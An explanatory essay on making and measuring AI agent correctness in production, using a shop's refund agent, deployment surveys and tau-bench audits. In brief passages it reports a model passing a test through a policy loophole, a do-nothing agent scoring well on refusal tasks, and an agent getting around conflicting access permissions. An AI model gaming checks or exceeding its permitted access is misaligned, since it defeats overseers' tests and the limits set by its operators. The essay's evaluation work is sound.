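# Ensuring and evaluating the correctness of AI agents in production

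## What an AI agent is and what it means for one to be correct

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished. An agent is in production when real users or real systems depend on it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found deployed agents in 26 fields, from banking to healthcare, and found that reliability was their developers' top challenge. That challenge includes both making an agent act correctly and showing that it does.

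*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a probabilistic model inside a harness, the ordinary software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and limits. The harness of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, has more than 196,000 lines of code. Because an agent's behaviour comes from the model and the harness together, *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats them as one system that engineers must specify and test. Putting the same model in a different harness makes a different agent, which may perform much better or worse.

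### One refund, step by step

Imagine an online shop that receives 2,000 refund requests a day and leaves them to an agent. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The harness assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives, out of the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and a description of each tool. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read or change something outside the model. This agent has four of them, and a smooth run uses each once:

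1. The model generates a request to read the order. The harness queries the database and adds the result to the prompt: one kettle, £40, twelve days since delivery.
2. The model requests the policy on damaged goods. The harness fetches the passage, which allows a full refund within 30 days of delivery.
3. The model concludes that the kettle qualifies and requests a payment of £40 to the customer's card. The harness calls the payment service, which returns a confirmation.
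4. The model requests an email telling the customer that the money is on its way, and the harness sends it.

The model then writes a closing message that requests no tool, and the loop stops. Each numbered item is a step, which is one model decision and the action it triggers. The complete attempt is a run, which many papers call a trajectory. No tool is dedicated to the most important decision, whether this customer should get the money. The model makes that decision somewhere in the text it generates between reading the policy and requesting the payment.

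*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. Each new call to the model includes the earlier tool calls and their results, so a misreading in step 1 can stay in the input to every later step. The run ends when the model stops requesting tools, and nothing in the basic loop checks whether the task is done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. For example, the transcript can include an email promising the customer £40 when the payment ledger shows no payment.

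### What a tester loses

Suppose the shop had written an ordinary program instead. Somebody would have turned the policy into a specification, which defines the right answer, and a programmer would have written a function that takes an order and returns an amount. A unit test, a few lines of code, would give the function a known order and compare the result with the right amount, here exactly £40. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) uses a definition in which the purpose of a unit test is to show that the unit does *not* meet its specification. A single check is informative because the function returns the same answer every time, and the tests are quick enough to run after every change.

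Repeatability suffers most when an agent takes over. A language model samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different tools, a different order of steps or a different answer. *AgentAssay* (2026) argues that it therefore no longer makes sense to compare the output with one expected answer or to give a plain verdict of pass or fail, because any single result may be due to chance. Testers have to estimate the probability of a pass instead. Debugging also gets harder, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out. If the kettle refund succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a genuine defect, an unlucky draw or a fault in the payment service. The paper compares this to the "flaky" tests of conventional software, which pass and fail with no change in the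 code. Such flakiness used to affect only some tests, but it is now normal in all tests that involve the model.

An agent still has a specification, but a weaker one. The shop's refund policy is written in prose, probably for staff with some common sense, and the model works from that prose. Testers call deciding whether an observed behaviour is correct the oracle problem. Huo and colleagues consider it especially acute for agents because correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued". For example, a test can check the one right amount to pay for the kettle, but it can't list the thousands of acceptable emails about it. Edge cases make the problem worse. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. It judges that the customer got a better solution that way, though an airline might well disagree.

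Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues wrote in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) that a service can fail because it violates its specification, or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Research on agents has paid more attention to the first kind of failure. Ge and colleagues sort 355 papers into five stages of development, and testing has the largest share and requirements the smallest.

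Unit tests still work on every part of an agent except the model, including the tools, memory and database queries. A programmer can test that the payment function never pays the same refund twice, and *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) likewise leaves conventional code to established techniques. But teams may not do this testing thoroughly. In ten widely used open-source agents, Xiong and colleagues examined the harness code that depends on model output, such as the code that parses a tool request and picks the function to run. The projects' own tests executed an average of 44% of the lines in this code and caught about a third of the faults that the researchers planted in it. A test generator that the researchers built for this code found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown.

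Untested code therefore probably causes some of the behaviour that looks like an erratic model. Coverage ranged from 5% of lines in one project to 93% in another, so teams that use familiar testing methods can close much of that gap. (These are public projects, mostly for coding; a company's private refund agent could have higher or lower coverage.) But these methods can't test the decision between steps 2 and 3. According to *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), tests of behaviour over several steps are also much less systematic in practice than conventional regression tests, which check that old functions still work after a change.

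### Capability, correctness and reliability

When an agent's outputs vary, "does the agent work?" is too vague to answer because it could refer to capability, correctness or reliability. Capability is whether the agent can do the task at all, so one success in twenty attempts is enough to show it. Correctness applies to a single run, which is correct if the agent achieved what was wanted without breaking a rule. If the agent pays £40 to the right card without checking who asked, the run is incorrect even though the ledger is right. Anthropic's sample refund test therefore checks that the agent verified the customer's identity as well as processed the refund. Reliability is the probability that the agent keeps behaving correctly over a stated period or number of tasks, under stated conditions.

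A demonstration shows that an agent can do a task, but people easily mistake it for evidence that the agent does the task reliably. Suppose the refund agent handles 99% of requests correctly and each run is independent. If it is shown to management on five requests, there is about a 95% chance that it gets all five right. In production, at about 2,000 requests a day, the same agent handles about 20 incorrectly every day.

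The standard definition of reliability comes from general engineering. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the *reliability of an item* as its ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. NIST, the US standards institute, applies nearly the same words to AI systems in its risk management framework. Another Electropedia entry, *reliability, &lt;measure&gt;*, defines reliability as the probability of performing this way, written R(t) for an interval from zero to t.

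Engineers can measure the interval in operating cycles or distance as well as clock time, and for an agent the natural unit is the run. If each run is correct with probability p, independently of the rest, the probability of n runs without a failure is R(n) = p^n. At 99.99% per run, the shop has about an 82% chance of getting through a day of 2,000 requests without an error. At 99.9%, the chance drops to about 14%. Both agents would look flawless in most demonstrations, and a reliability figure given without an interval could make either one look good.

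The standards provide a respectable definition of reliability, although Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan complain in *New Paper* that the AI industry lacks even a good one. Agent developers mostly lack an agreed way to specify "as required" and "given conditions". The technical paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and holds that these are independent of raw capability. On the standard definition, reliability can't be completely independent of capability, since an agent that never manages a refund has a reliability of zero at refunds. But they are right in practice that a less capable system can be very reliable within narrow limits and a highly capable one can be unreliable.

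### What a reliability claim needs

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) hold in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. Providing each of these for the shop takes some work.

The definition of failure must cover unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results. A wrong amount is a failure, and so is paying a stranger, revealing a customer's address or announcing a refund that never happened. Pan, Hong and Xie count passing a request to a human as reliable behaviour if the system has recognised that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. That seems right, but an agent that passed all 2,000 requests to staff would have no recorded failures and be useless, so the shop also needs a limit on hand-overs. Pan, Hong and Xie also count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure.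 This is harder to apply because the shop sees only the reasoning that the model writes out, which they warn can be a rationalisation after the fact.

The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim is meant to hold. The shop might limit it to requests in English about orders under £500, but it should include customers who lie about cracked kettles. The envelope should also cover documents. Pan, Hong and Xie describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current and a technician acts on it, though no single component appears to have failed. The shop would have the same problem if last year's refund policy were left in the search index.

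Evidence means measured results for the exact configuration in use, from tests before release and monitoring afterwards. An average score on a public benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) measures capability and cannot replace those results. When the shop changes the prompt, the model, a tool or the policy, earlier results no longer cover whatever the change affects, so the shop has to retest it.

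"Our agent is 97% accurate" meets none of these requirements. A usable claim would be that, for English requests on orders under £500, with this model, this prompt and the policy of 1 November, at least 995 requests in 1,000 end without a wrong payment, a privacy breach or a false statement to the customer, and at most one in ten goes to staff. The graded runs behind those numbers would be included with the claim.

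### Ensuring and evaluating

Developers design an agent to meet such a claim and measure whether it does. Avižienis and colleagues make the same distinction for computing in general. They say that preventing and tolerating faults provides the ability to deliver trustworthy service, while removing and forecasting faults provides justified confidence in that ability. For example, developers might design a payment tool to refuse amounts above the order price, then measure the agent's correctness by running it on 500 old requests with known right answers.

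Ensuring correctness and evaluating it depend on each other. Without measurement, a team that rewrites the prompt after a complaint cannot tell whether it fixed one failure and caused two others; Anthropic describes such teams as "flying blind". Measurement in turn depends on what the designers built in. Ge and colleagues report that users of Claude Research, an Anthropic system that delegates searches to several agents, complained that it missed readily available information. The developers could not tell whether poor queries, bad choices of source or broken tools were to blame until they added software that traced each run. Design can also reduce how much a team has to measure. If the payment tool cannot overpay, the shop can test that one function exhaustively instead of looking for overpayments in thousands of model decisions.

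Four difficulties make all of this harder for agents than for the kettle function. Outputs vary, so one good run proves little. Agents often act in long sequences, and a mistake in the first step may surface only in the last. Huo and colleagues report that agents that fix problems in software projects often take more than 40 steps. What counts as success is often unclear, even to the people who commissioned the agent. And many results are hard to verify in time to be useful. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found that coding agents are an exception because a compiler and a test suite can check their work quickly, whereas the developers of an insurance agent learned of its errors through financial losses and delayed approvals for patients.

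## What deployment teams say holds them back

*Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan and colleagues, provides the best evidence that correctness is the main obstacle, but that evidence is much weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

From July to October 2025 the researchers ran a 47-question online survey, which they advertised at two events for agent developers, at a Berkeley research retreat and on social media. They received 306 valid responses, 86 of them about agents in production or in a pilot (a trial with a limited group of users). Between April and November they also interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each. Fourteen had an agent in full production and six had one in a final pilot.

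Respondents to the questionnaire ranked five categories of challenge. "Core technical performance" came first for 37.9% of them, "compliance and user trust" for 17.2% and "transparency and governance" for 3.4%. Pan and colleagues base their conclusion about reliability largely on this ranking.

They base their claim that correctness lies behind the problem on three difficulties that recurred in the interviews. Teams found it hard to build a set of test tasks with known answers, and 15 of the 20 did without one. Three teams struggled to fit their agent into the automated tests that ordinary software has to pass before each release. They had regression tests from older systems but found no good way to adapt them to outputs that vary. Many agents, such as the one for insurance, worked in fields where nobody could check a result quickly. All three are difficulties in showing that an agent is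 correct. Two teams also volunteered that the models were already capable enough for their purposes.

### Eleven people

The percentages describe 29 people, not 306 or even 86. Every question was optional, and the ranking came in an extra part of the questionnaire that respondents saw only if they agreed to continue. So 37.9% is eleven people, 17.2% is five and 3.4% is one. With so few answers, the true share behind the 37.9% figure could plausibly be from about 23% to 56% among similar developers. Even that range assumes a random sample, which this was not.

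The other twelve people ranked "data and model integrity" or "system integration and validation" first, one more than the number who ranked technical performance first.

"Core technical performance" covers consistent, correct behaviour, but also scaling to more users, response times and the use of computing power, so a developer whose agent was always right but too slow would have put this category first. Pan and colleagues filed testing and validation under integration, so a team whose only trouble was proving correctness may have voted for integration instead. The count for core technical performance may therefore include teams that weren't worried about correctness and leave out teams that were. The published figures don't show how many of the eleven had correctness in mind.

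Versions of the paper also describe the 29 answers differently. They are about deployed agents according to one appendix, and about agents at every stage of development according to another. In the second appendix, 16 people put technical performance first, which would be 55% of 29 rather than the 37.9% in the main text.

Pan and colleagues list the ranking question under "current limitations and ongoing development priorities", which is not the same as asking what blocks a release. A team might work hardest on reliability because it can't launch without it, or because it launched months ago and has no more serious problem.

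The choice of participants may also skew the ranking. The researchers found their interviewees through their own professional networks and at technical events, and most questionnaire respondents were software or machine-learning engineers, so the study probably missed people such as company lawyers who had vetoed an agent. It also concentrates on agents that reached users, which, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, favours successes. They cite another study in which 95% of agent deployments failed. The ranking overstates the importance of correctness if most of those deployments failed because of legal objections or lack of money, and understates it if they failed because of errors.

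The finding is still worth considering despite these limitations, because the interviews are detailed and consistent with each other. But they date from 2025, when teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and 29 answers are too few to establish the main obstacle. Larger surveys can at least show whether other people give the same answer.

### Larger surveys and their sponsors

Vendors paid for most of the larger surveys. LangChain makes software for building and evaluating agents, so its *State of Agent Engineering* reached people much like those who answered Pan and colleagues. Confluent, whose software streams data between a company's systems, surveyed IT leaders for *AI ambitions at risk* (2026). Help Net Security's *Most agentic AI projects in production have stalled over data problems* has the fullest list of their answers. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*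 draws on a survey the company ran with the research firm Material.

| Survey | Who answered | Leading barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 29 agent developers, July–October 2025 | Technical performance 38%, compliance and trust 17% (first places only) |
| LangChain | 1,340 people, November–December 2025; 63% in technology, about half at firms with fewer than 100 staff | Quality about a third, latency 20% |
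| Confluent, with figures from Help Net Security | 4,625 IT leaders in 14 countries, 2026 report; all at companies with 500 or more staff | Skills and readiness 69%, model reliability and variability 68%, data 66%, governance 65% |
| Anthropic | More than 500 US technical leaders, late 2025 | Integration 46%, implementation cost 43%, data 42%, change management 39% |

LangChain's result supports that of Pan and colleagues. About a third of people who build agents name reliability or quality as their main barrier, more than name any other. LangChain's "quality" category is also broad, and includes tone of voice and adherence to company policy.

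Respondents to Confluent's survey could choose several barriers. The four shares add up to 268%, so each person chose between two and three of the four on average, and only four percentage points separate the highest share from the lowest. This makes a main obstacle hard to identify. Confluent's announcement nevertheless presents data infrastructure as the main barrier, citing the 66% for data but omitting the 68% for reliability.

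The barriers that Anthropic reports do not include correctness. But Anthropic does not show which options people could choose from, so correctness may not have been one of them.

Companies that sponsor surveys tend to find the problem that their products solve. Jitterbit, which sells integration software, found that nearly two-thirds of companies still working towards full automation struggled with integration. Docker, whose software packages and isolates programs, found that security was the top barrier at every stage of adoption. LangChain, which sells evaluation tools, found problems with quality, and Anthropic, which sells models, found obstacles on the customer's side. This can happen without dishonesty, because a sponsor writes the answer options and often recruits respondents from its own circle. Confluent, for example, surveyed only people who already knew about data streaming. Pan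 and colleagues have less commercial interest in the results, although two of them work at IBM, which owns Confluent.

Respondents' jobs probably affect their answers as much as the survey's sponsor does. Engineers who watch an agent fail name quality, while IT leaders, who are responsible for the systems around it, name skills and data about as often as quality. Concern about correctness also extends beyond the people who deploy agents. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, which The Decoder covered, 87% were concerned about the accuracy of agents and 81% about security and privacy, though only 14% used agents daily.

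Builders name correctness as an obstacle more often than anything else, while IT leaders name it about as often as several others. How much the other explanations add depends on whether they are separate from correctness. One test is to imagine that the refund agent reasoned faultlessly about everything it read and that the shop could prove it. Any obstacle that remained would be separate from the agent's correctness.

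### Integration and messy data

An agent can't complete a task correctly if it can't reach the data the task needs. Suppose the shop keeps its delivery records in a twenty-year-old warehouse system that has no interface for other software. The kettle refund then fails at step 1, before the model has decided anything. Such problems are common. In a survey of 413 practitioners and leaders by DataRobot (2026), which sells AI software, 56% named integration with old systems as a blocker for agents that do critical work. Confluent found that 72% of IT leaders lacked adequate infrastructure for processing data in real time, and that 65% had trouble with fragmented ownership of data. Missing connections would stop even a faultless agent, so they are a separate obstacle from the agent's own correctness, and probably the clearest example of one.

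Bad data is harder to separate from unreliability. If the database records yesterday's delivery as forty days old, the agent will reject a valid claim. Its reasoning is sound, but the run is still incorrect because the customer was owed £40 and didn't get it. Many respondents seem to make this connection. In the Australian part of Confluent's survey, according to KBI.Media's *AI ambitions at risk*, 93% agreed that data streaming platforms help agents by making language models more reliable. Confluent sells such platforms, so it is not a neutral source. Still, few people would agree unless they thought poor data made models unreliable. If they did think so, Confluent's 66% for data and 68% for reliability partly count the same problem twice.

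Integration also makes correctness harder to prove. One team with a voice agent told Pan and colleagues that it could test the core features without much data, but that most of its engineering went into each client's tools, products and local phrasing. Building a test set for each client was impractical.

### Security and permissions

Pan and colleagues are outliers in reporting security as a secondary concern. In DataRobot's survey, 73% named security risks as a blocker for critical agents, more than any other blocker. In a Harvard Business Review survey covered by Fortune (2025), cybersecurity and privacy ranked first at 31%, ahead of the quality of data output at 23%. In LangChain's survey, security ranked second among respondents at companies with more than 2,000 employees, higher than it did overall.

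The gap exists partly because Pan and colleagues' questionnaire put defence against attacks under integration and privacy under compliance, so respondents could not choose security as its own category. It also exists partly because about half of the deployed agents in the study serve a company's own employees, who have less reason to attack them than outsiders do.

Security is part of correctness if a shop's operating envelope includes hostile customers, because a faultless agent would refuse a fraudster's message. The strongest argument for treating security separately is that average accuracy is a poor guide to how an agent handles an adversary. An agent may handle 99.9% of ordinary refund requests correctly and still fail every time on one message that a fraudster has carefully refined and can send 500 times.

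Other security problems would remain even if the agent made no mistakes. A thief could still steal the password to the payment service, or a regulator could forbid the shop to send customer data to an outside model provider. Correct behavior would only partly solve permission problems. One interviewed team tried to give its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around them where tools or documents had conflicting permissions. The access controls are at fault there, but they would do less harm if the agent never tried to read documents it shouldn't.

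Some surveys don't separate security concerns from reliability concerns. The consulting firm McKinsey's chart *Reported challenges in adopting agentic AI, % of respondents* combines them in a single option, "security, reliability, or hallucinations", which 26% of respondents chose. We can't tell how many of them were worried about hackers and how many about incorrect output, such as an invented refund policy.

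### Cost and unclear return

An agent can lose money even if it makes no mistakes. Saving a clerk ten minutes, for example, is worth little to a shop unless it needs fewer clerks or sells more as a result. McKinsey's figures for 2026 fit this explanation fairly well. The firm surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, and according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, no business function had more than 12% of respondents scaling up agents. About 80% told McKinsey that AI had improved individual productivity, but ITPro reports a striking gap between those gains and the effect on the whole enterprise, with rising costs among the remaining problems.

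Other evidence suggests that cost is less of an obstacle. LangChain's respondents cited cost less often than in earlier years, and fewer than 15% of the companies still automating in Jitterbit's survey had trouble with budgets. Several teams told Pan and colleagues that running costs were negligible compared with the salaries of the doctors or engineers their agents assist. In Anthropic's survey, 80% of respondents said that agents already brought measurable returns, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in that answer. Cost seems to be a serious obstacle for some kinds of work, especially cheap work in large volumes, and a minor one for others.

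Some cost problems are also correctness problems. Suppose a shop pays £3 for a clerk to handle a refund request and 30p for an agent to do it. On 2,000 requests a day, the agent saves £5,400 if nobody checks its decisions. If a clerk has to check every decision, at £2 each, the saving drops to £1,400. The shop would probably describe the £4,000 spent on checking as a cost problem, but it pays that money because it can't show that the agent is right.

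Many teams are similarly unsure of the return on their agents because they have never measured it. Only 39% of respondents with deployed agents had compared them with an alternative such as older software or human staff. Some had nothing to compare them with, while others had an old process that mixed people, documents and software, which made a fair comparison difficult.

### Organisational change

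According to SecureWorld's *Agentic AI Adoption Gap Is a Security and Change Management Problem*, McKinsey asked thousands of business leaders what holds agents back at scale, and they put change management and siloed departments ahead of infrastructure, budget or model capability. Confluent's respondents also put skills and organisational readiness first, by one point. In Anthropic's survey, 51% of small and medium-sized businesses struggled with employee resistance and training needs.

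The refund agent shows how this could be the deeper problem. Customer service, finance and the warehouse may disagree about when a cracked kettle deserves a refund. The old process worked because clerks called each other to settle such cases. The agent has only the written policy, and however well it reasons, it can't determine from that which department is right.

Some organizational obstacles are nearly the same thing as the correctness problem. If a shop's departments disagree about refunds, it has no definition of a correct run and can't test for one. A manager who refuses to approve the agent because nobody can show how often it errs may seem resistant to change, but evidence of its reliability would persuade them. It would not persuade clerks who fear for their jobs, since a faultless agent might threaten those jobs most.

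It is unclear how large the organisational obstacle is, because two McKinsey results disagree. In *Reported challenges in adopting agentic AI*, internal resistance and change management came last of eight options, with 16%, and gaps in talent came first, with 31%. Since both results have the same sponsor, the disagreement probably comes from differences in who was asked and how the options were worded.

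### How agents reach production anyway

Pan and colleagues point to a paradox in their results. The teams' leading challenge is reliability, yet they have deployed agents to users.

Part of the paradox comes from asking respondents to rank their problems, since one problem will come first even if none is serious. Respondents also rated the severity of latency, the delay before an agent responds. Four of 27 said that it ruled out deployment or would be their first priority after deployment, while 16 called it marginal. They weren't asked a comparable question about correctness, so it is unknown how many of the eleven had an agent whose release was ever in doubt.

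Pan and colleagues convincingly explain the rest. Teams cut the job down until the agent is reliable enough at what is left, rather than waiting for it to become reliable at everything, and they keep people involved. Most of the deployed agents take no more than ten steps before a person intervenes, and in several of the interviewed companies an expert carries out the final action. In terms of the engineering definition of reliability, these teams have narrowed the "given conditions" until the agent can perform "as required". The shop could do the same tomorrow by letting the agent read the order, look up the policy and draft a decision, while a clerk issues the refund. That agent would be in production, but the shop still wouldn't know whether it could safely pay 2,000 refunds a day by itself.

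Unreliability may therefore lead teams to give an agent a smaller job more often than it stops them from launching one. Surveys of barriers to production are bad at detecting this, because a team that did so would truthfully report that its agent is live. The questionnaire provides some indirect evidence. When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems to the sample, the agents ran for more steps without human intervention than the deployed ones did. Either teams reduce an agent's freedom before release, or the more ambitious agents don't reach release.

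Organisations still have trouble after their agents reach production. Help Net Security reports that among organisations in Confluent's survey with agents in production, 77% had stalled projects because of the barriers they named, and 61% called abandoned projects a problem. Only one of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let its agent explore without a fixed workflow. That agent runs only in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real environment, and automated tests check its final output.

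## How to define success and failure for an agent's task

Somebody has to decide which of the shop agent's runs count as correct before anyone can test it, whether it pays 2,000 refunds a day or only drafts them for a clerk. That decision is easy for the cracked kettle request but harder for many others.

Customers and test writers both leave out details that an agent needs. A customer who has bought two kettles might write that "my kettle" is cracked, so the agent has to guess which one or ask. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. They judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones lacked necessary detail. In one, a customer with two cards on file asks to pay with "the credit card", and the benchmark accepts only one of them.

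A task may also have several acceptable outcomes. A refund or a replacement could each resolve the kettle case, if the policy allows either. Experts also disagree, even about work other experts have approved. The research organisation METR (2026) asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved about 68%.

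An agent can get the right result in a forbidden way, so a definition of success needs criteria for the process as well as the outcome.

### Writing the definition

The shop first defines the end state, which is what must be true in its systems when the run finishes. For the kettle refund, the payment ledger must show one refund of £40 to the original card, and the customer must have an email that matches the ledger. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends listing every end state that a successful agent could reach. It also recommends checking things the agent had no reason to change, such as other customers' orders.

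They also warn against end states that are too easy to reach. In 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The benchmark counts an unchanged database as success, so an agent that returns empty responses passes all of these tasks. That agent outscored one built on GPT-4o. For a refusal, the shop should therefore require both that the ledger is unchanged and that the customer received the correct reason.

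The shop should next define the rules that must hold throughout the run. Rabanser and colleagues checked complete tau-bench transcripts against four: no unauthorised changes, correct amounts, verified identity, and no giving in to customers who try to get round the policy. Pan, Hong and Xie suggest writing an operating procedure like one for a human operator. It would list permitted tools and targets, prohibited actions, required checks, conditions for stopping or asking for help, and actions that need a person's confirmation. The shop should fix the sequence of steps only where it matters. For example, the agent must check identity before it pays, but it can read the policy before or after it reads the order.

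Then the shop grades failures by severity. Rabanser and colleagues give a violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and count only the worst violation in each run. They multiply the share of runs with a violation by the average weight of those runs, and subtract the product from 1 to get a safety score. Suppose one refund agent commits a low-severity violation in 4% of runs and another commits a high-severity one in 1%. Both score 0.99, but on 2,000 requests a day that means 80 clumsy emails from one agent and 20 payments to strangers from the other. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average because averages hide rare disasters, and the same reasoning favours a separate limit for each class:

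| Severity | Example | Limit the shop might set |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent asks a question that the order record already answers | 20 runs in 1,000 |
| Medium | The agent pays £45 instead of £40, or refuses a valid claim | 4 runs in 1,000 |
| High | The agent pays a stranger or reveals a customer's address | 1 run in 10,000 |

The shop must also define when asking a question or handing the task to a person counts as success. Asking is right when the request fits more than one order and the records don't show which one is meant. Handing over is right when the policy doesn't cover the case or reserves the decision for a person. An agent that guesses between two kettles has failed even if it guesses correctly, because it will guess wrong on another day.

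Last, two experts label the same cases separately and compare their answers. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar routine that OpenAI used to check a coding benchmark. Five engineers judged each suspect task independently before using an automated analysis of it, and escalated their disagreements. Some disagreements are simple mistakes. Others happen because the policy doesn't cover the case. Somebody with authority over refunds then has to add the missing sentence, because a vote would leave the next expert with the same problem.

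This kind of labelling reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, used double-blind labelling followed by expert review, but *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) still found errors throughout the part it examined.

### Three refund requests

The kettle from the first section is the clear case, since it falls well inside the 30-day limit. Both experts write down the same end state: one refund of £40 to the original card and a truthful email. They both leave the wording of the email open.

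Now suppose a customer reported a crack on day 29, got no reply and wrote again on day 33. The policy allows a refund "within 30 days of delivery". The customer service expert would give the refund because the customer first complained in time. The finance expert would refuse because the request in front of the agent is three days late. Both readings fit the text. Until the shop chooses one, the correct outcome is a hand-over, and an agent that refunds or refuses has failed. If the shop decides that the first report counts and adds this to the policy, the correct outcome becomes a £40 refund. The agent can work that out only by looking at the customer's earlier message, and none of its four tools can do that, so labelling this case also shows that the agent needs another tool.

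In the third case the customer is genuine, the kettle is cracked and £40 reaches the right card, but the agent never compared the sender's address with the one on the order. The run meets every outcome criterion, but it is incorrect because it breaks a process rule. A grader that looks only at the ledger will miss this failure. Nobody lost anything this time, but it makes more sense to grade severity by the risk, because an agent that skips the check for a real customer will probably skip it for a thief. If refunds can go only to the original card, a thief gains little and "medium" seems fair. If the agent can also send money to a new card, the same omission is a high-severity failure.

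### Criteria that shift during grading

Experts often change their criteria as they work through cases. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), a study of people grading language model outputs, calls this criteria drift. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria while grading, especially when they explained what was wrong with bad outputs. They also sometimes gave an output a bad grade to be consistent with their earlier grades, even though they didn't think it was bad.

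It is unclear how much of this drift is learning. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that some themes became less common in people's criteria once they were reviewing actual outputs, and raises the possibility that people were fitting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) has a better example of learning. A participant who already had a criterion for blood loss added one for age after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children than in adults. But even a sensible new criterion may not apply to other cases. Instructors in the research for *ValiAssist* (2026), a tool for checking AI-written feedback on programming, hesitated to apply a criterion at scale because they couldn't tell whether it held beyond the case that had prompted it.

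The shop should therefore treat its first definition as a draft. The two experts could label 50 old requests, revise the definition, relabel the same 50, and then label 50 they haven't seen. If they need to change little in the definition after that last set, it is probably stable enough to build on.

### Golden sets and what they cost

The labelled cases become a golden set, a collection of test tasks whose correct outcomes experts have agreed on. Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built a set like this. One wrote its tasks from scratch with experts in the field, and four used existing material such as system logs, support tickets and old test cases. Their routines were similar, although they worked in fields as different as human resources and cloud infrastructure. A team starts with a small set of questions and agreed answers, collects data on what users do and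 complain about, and has experts review that material and add to the set.

The shop can draw test cases from its many old requests, but it shouldn't treat the clerks' decisions as the right answers, because clerks make mistakes and some decisions will have followed last year's policy. The test set should also include more refusals, hand-overs and attempted frauds than a random sample would. Otherwise an agent that approves everything could get a respectable score.

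Labelling is slow. If two experts spend 15 minutes each on 200 requests, the shop has used 100 hours before anyone discusses a disagreement. Other agents need far more work per case. In the December 2025 version of their study, Pan and colleagues describe a team that took months to create about 40 scenarios and another six months to reach roughly 100. Each scenario combined an environment, a problem and a solution, so the team probably had to build a working situation for the agent as well as agree on an answer. Its later pace was about ten scenarios a month. (How many cases a release decision requires is a separate question, but 100 is not many.)

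At that pace, a company that adapts its agent to each client will find it almost impossible to write enough scenarios for all of them. If the maker of the refund agent sells it to 30 shops and wants 40 scenarios for each, it needs 1,200 scenarios, or ten years of work. It can't just copy one shop's set to another, because the correct answers depend on the shop's policy, products and tools. A refund on day 20 is correct in a shop that allows 30 days but wrong in one that allows 14. The maker could share part of the work by writing general cases, such as "a request one day after the deadline", and filling in each shop's numbers, but it would still need new cases for local tools and exceptions. The interviewed teams without a golden set relied on feedback from users and clients or on A/B tests, which compare two versions of an agent on live traffic.

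### When the answer key is wrong

A faulty definition of success can do more harm than having none, because people trust the precise numbers it produces. To pass one airline task in tau-bench, an agent must issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows the certificate only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wants to do neither, so an agent that follows the policy fails the task.

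Cuadron and colleagues estimate that faults in the data capped airline scores at roughly 70%. They corrected the answers, filled in the vague instructions, and reran three models. GPT-5 rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 51.3% to 72.1%, and Qwen3, an open-weight model, from 49.3% to 58.5%. GPT-5 went from last place to first, so anyone who had chosen a model by the original scores would have ruled out the strongest of the three. Correct grading doesn't explain the whole rise in scores, because clearer instructions also made some tasks easier.

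Rabanser and colleagues relied on this audit to drop 24 of the 50 airline tasks as erroneous. That is fewer than the 31 vague instructions, perhaps because some of those still had only one sensible answer. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the remaining 26 tasks lists the reasons for exclusion, which include wrong passenger details in the answer key, cancellations that the policy forbids, and past dates that make the requested action impossible.

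Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy and also improved the agents' measured calibration, which is how well their stated confidence matches their success rate. If an agent reports 90% confidence on each of ten tasks and gets nine right, it is perfectly calibrated. But if errors in the answer key cause three of those nine to be marked wrong, its measured success rate falls to 60% and it looks badly overconfident. A team might then spend weeks correcting a fault that exists only in its test set. Removing the faulty tasks did not reliably improve measured consistency or robustness.

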